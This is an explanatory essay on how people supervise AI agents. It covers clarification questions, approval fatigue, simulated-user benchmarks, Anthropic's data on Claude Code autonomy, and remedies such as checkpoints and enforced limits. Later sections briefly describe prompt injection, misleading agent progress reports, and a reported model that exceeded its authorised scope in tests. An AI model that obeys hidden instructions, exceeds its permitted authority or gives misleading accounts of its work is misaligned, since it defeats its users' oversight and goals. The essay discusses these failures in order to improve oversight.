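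Wu and colleagues also asked 201 people to write a document, such as a blog post, over at least eight turns with one of three assistants: the original model, the original model with an instruction to ask questions, or the trained model. People who used the trained model were 17.6 per cent more satisfied and took 10.4 per cent less time than those who used the original. They took 15.6 per cent less time than those who used the instructed model, which one user complained "asked me the same questions over and over". A user of the trained model also had to repeat information. Telling a model to ask more is therefore a poor substitute for training it to ask when the answer matters, and even the trained model needed a better record of what people had already told it.

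Requests for permission tire people too. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, a newsletter article, reports that people approve 93 per cent of what agents ask to do. The figure doesn't show whether people read the requests, because nearly all of the requests may have been reasonable. But at that rate, someone who approves everything without reading will seldom notice any difference until a harmful request comes along.

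The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog in August 2026 that "confirmation fatigue is real". He considers auto mode, in which software checks an agent's actions, safer than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. He notes that auto mode would not have prevented the harmful action in 11 per cent of the cases he was discussing.

### Testing agents with simulated users

Testing every version of an agent with people is slow, so researchers often have a language model play the user. In τ-bench, the simulated user is a customer with a goal, and the agent must help while following a company's rules. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes a later version, τ²-bench, in which the user can also act on the shared environment. This is closer to joint activity, as when a support agent can change account settings but only the customer can restart the phone.

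In such tests, the simulated user decides when to reveal information and sometimes what to do. A mistake by the simulated user can therefore look like a failure of the agent. *UserProxyBench* scores the simulated user separately to detect such mistakes, but it measures only whether the simulated user follows its instructions, not whether it behaves like a person.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 airline and shopping tasks, and then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent, which was GPT-5.2 in every case, succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulated users.

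The simulated users made the agent's work easier. Almost half of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15 per cent of people's, and only 1 per cent were short, compared with 29 per cent of people's. Simulated customers often supplied a full name, email address and order number at once, where a person would just ask for help with a return. They also complained less when something went wrong. An agent trained with such users has little need to learn when to ask questions, because they have usually already given the information it needs.

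Making a simulator more realistic was difficult. When Zhou and colleagues told one model how people behave, some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale. Models that other researchers had trained to act like users did no better.

The automatic measure of success, which compared the final state of the company's database with the expected one, was also unreliable. People judged 71 per cent of the conversations it marked as failures to be successes, and 33 per cent of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes. The gap between 63.6 and 77.8 per cent still shows that the type of user affects the result, but neither number is a good estimate of how often customers got what they wanted.

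In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do shopping tasks with an AI agent. Tests with simulated users overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. The simulated users were the poorest stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Developers who rely on them could therefore overlook problems that affect some groups more than others.

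Even the people in these studies were helping with someone else's goal. Those in Zhou's study played a customer from written instructions, so they had no purchase of their own to reconsider. We can therefore learn more from these studies about how people express a goal than about how they revise one.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of real interactions, in which people had their own goals. Many were with Claude Code, its coding agent. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted by the user. Half of all turns took less than about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand took more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier. Runs of several hours were therefore rare in Claude Code then, although Anthropic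 says that some systems with several agents already worked for hours without people.

Experienced users of Claude Code gave it more freedom than new users did, but also interrupted it more often. By default, it needs a person's approval for each action, but users can let it act without asking. New users allowed this in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40 per cent. The more experienced group interrupted in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. If interruptions were independent, a ten-turn session would have a 61 per cent chance of at least one interruption at the higher rate and a 40 per cent chance at the lower rate.

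Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking every step and instead watch for trouble. This is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. Some of the increase in automatic approval may just be people changing a default they never liked. The study did not measure whether users interrupted at the right moments.

Both the agent and the person could stop the work, for different reasons.

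| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather test results or diagnostic information | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
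| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 5 per cent of interruptions were to change the request, while 32 per cent were to give the agent information or correct it. Most of the problems in these sessions therefore seem to have come from gaps in the agent's information, which a better instruction or a well-timed question might have filled. These figures leave out people who changed their minds between turns.

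On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as it did on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. So it asks more when there is probably more to be unsure about. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the agent's questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

People also supervised agents less closely on harder tasks. Among agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Only 0.8 per cent of actions, or about 8,000 in a sample of nearly a million, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

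Anthropic sells the product it studied, and its own model sorted the data, sometimes overestimating how much people were involved. Software is unusually easy to test, so a lawyer who has to check an agent's work line by line may never become as relaxed about it as an experienced programmer is.

### What to show the person, and when

The remedies for sparse feedback differ in what they show the person and how early they show it. None of these studies compared the remedies directly, so the argument for each depends partly on reasoning.

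| Remedy | What the person sees | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed plan | How the agent has interpreted the instruction | Before the work starts | Can't cover problems that appear later |
| Checkpoint | A finished part of the work, while the agent waits | At set points | Holds up the job if nobody is there |
| Progress report | The agent's account of its work so far | During the work, without stopping it | The account may be wrong |
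| Reversible action | The result, with a way to undo it | Afterwards | Someone has to notice the mistake |
| Limit of authority | A refusal or a request for permission | When the agent reaches the limit | Someone has to foresee the danger |

A plan is most useful for the early choices that everything else depends on. For the login page, it could list the password rules, the database and the browsers, so the programmer can correct all three in one reply. Because people leave details open until they need them, the plan should also mark which choices the agent will bring back later. Chen's results suggest that the agent should write a new plan after each change, leaving out the rejected ideas, and work from that plan instead of the whole conversation.

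The best spacing for checkpoints depends on the cost of looking. Suppose an agent takes one wrong turn at a random moment in a four-hour job, and everything it does from then until the next checkpoint is wasted. If each check takes 2 minutes and always reveals the mistake, the average cost in minutes with a check every T minutes is

2 × 240/T + T/2

Checking every 10 minutes uses up 53 minutes of the person's and the agent's time combined, checking every half hour uses up 31, and checking every two hours uses up 64. The total is lowest when the person checks about every 31 minutes. This counts a wasted minute of the agent's time as equal to a minute of the person's. If the agent's time counts for only a tenth as much, the best interval rises to about 98 minutes. People who let an agent run for longer may therefore be choosing sensibly, provided that its mistakes waste only its own time.

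Progress reports interrupt the person less because they can be read at any time, but they depend on the agent's account of its own work. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual paper that reports no experiment, warns that fluent explanations can hide weak evidence and that repeated updates can widen a disagreement instead of correcting it. For example, if a programmer asks for a login page for staff and the agent assumes it is for customers, the agent could send five accurate reports about passwords and layout without mentioning who the page is for. Each report would make the programmer more confident. A report should therefore restate the goal and the assumptions behind the work, and attach evidence that the agent cannot edit, such as the results of protected tests.

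When actions are reversible, wrong guesses are easier to fix, so the agent needs to ask less often. If undoing a mistake takes 5 minutes instead of 30, the confidence below which the agent should ask falls from 93 to 60 per cent. For an action that would destroy 50 hours of work, it rises to 99.93 per cent, which is so close to certainty that the agent should always ask. A backup makes deleting a file reversible, but nothing can reverse sending a message that a customer has already read.

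Limits of authority are the only remedy in the table that doesn't depend on the agent understanding the person. A company can give an agent a copy of its customer database to work on, with no password for the real one, or a payment card with a $50 limit. These limits also help against prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent will read. Willison worries about this more than about accidental damage. An agent that follows such instructions is working towards a stranger's goal, and a plan it agreed with its user beforehand won't stop it.

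Software outside the model should enforce the most important limits, because a written instruction works only if the model follows it. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Enforced limits can also fail if they have a gap nobody noticed, and they can block useful work if they are too tight. When an agent reaches a limit, it should report what it was trying to do and why, so the person can decide whether to change the limit or the plan.
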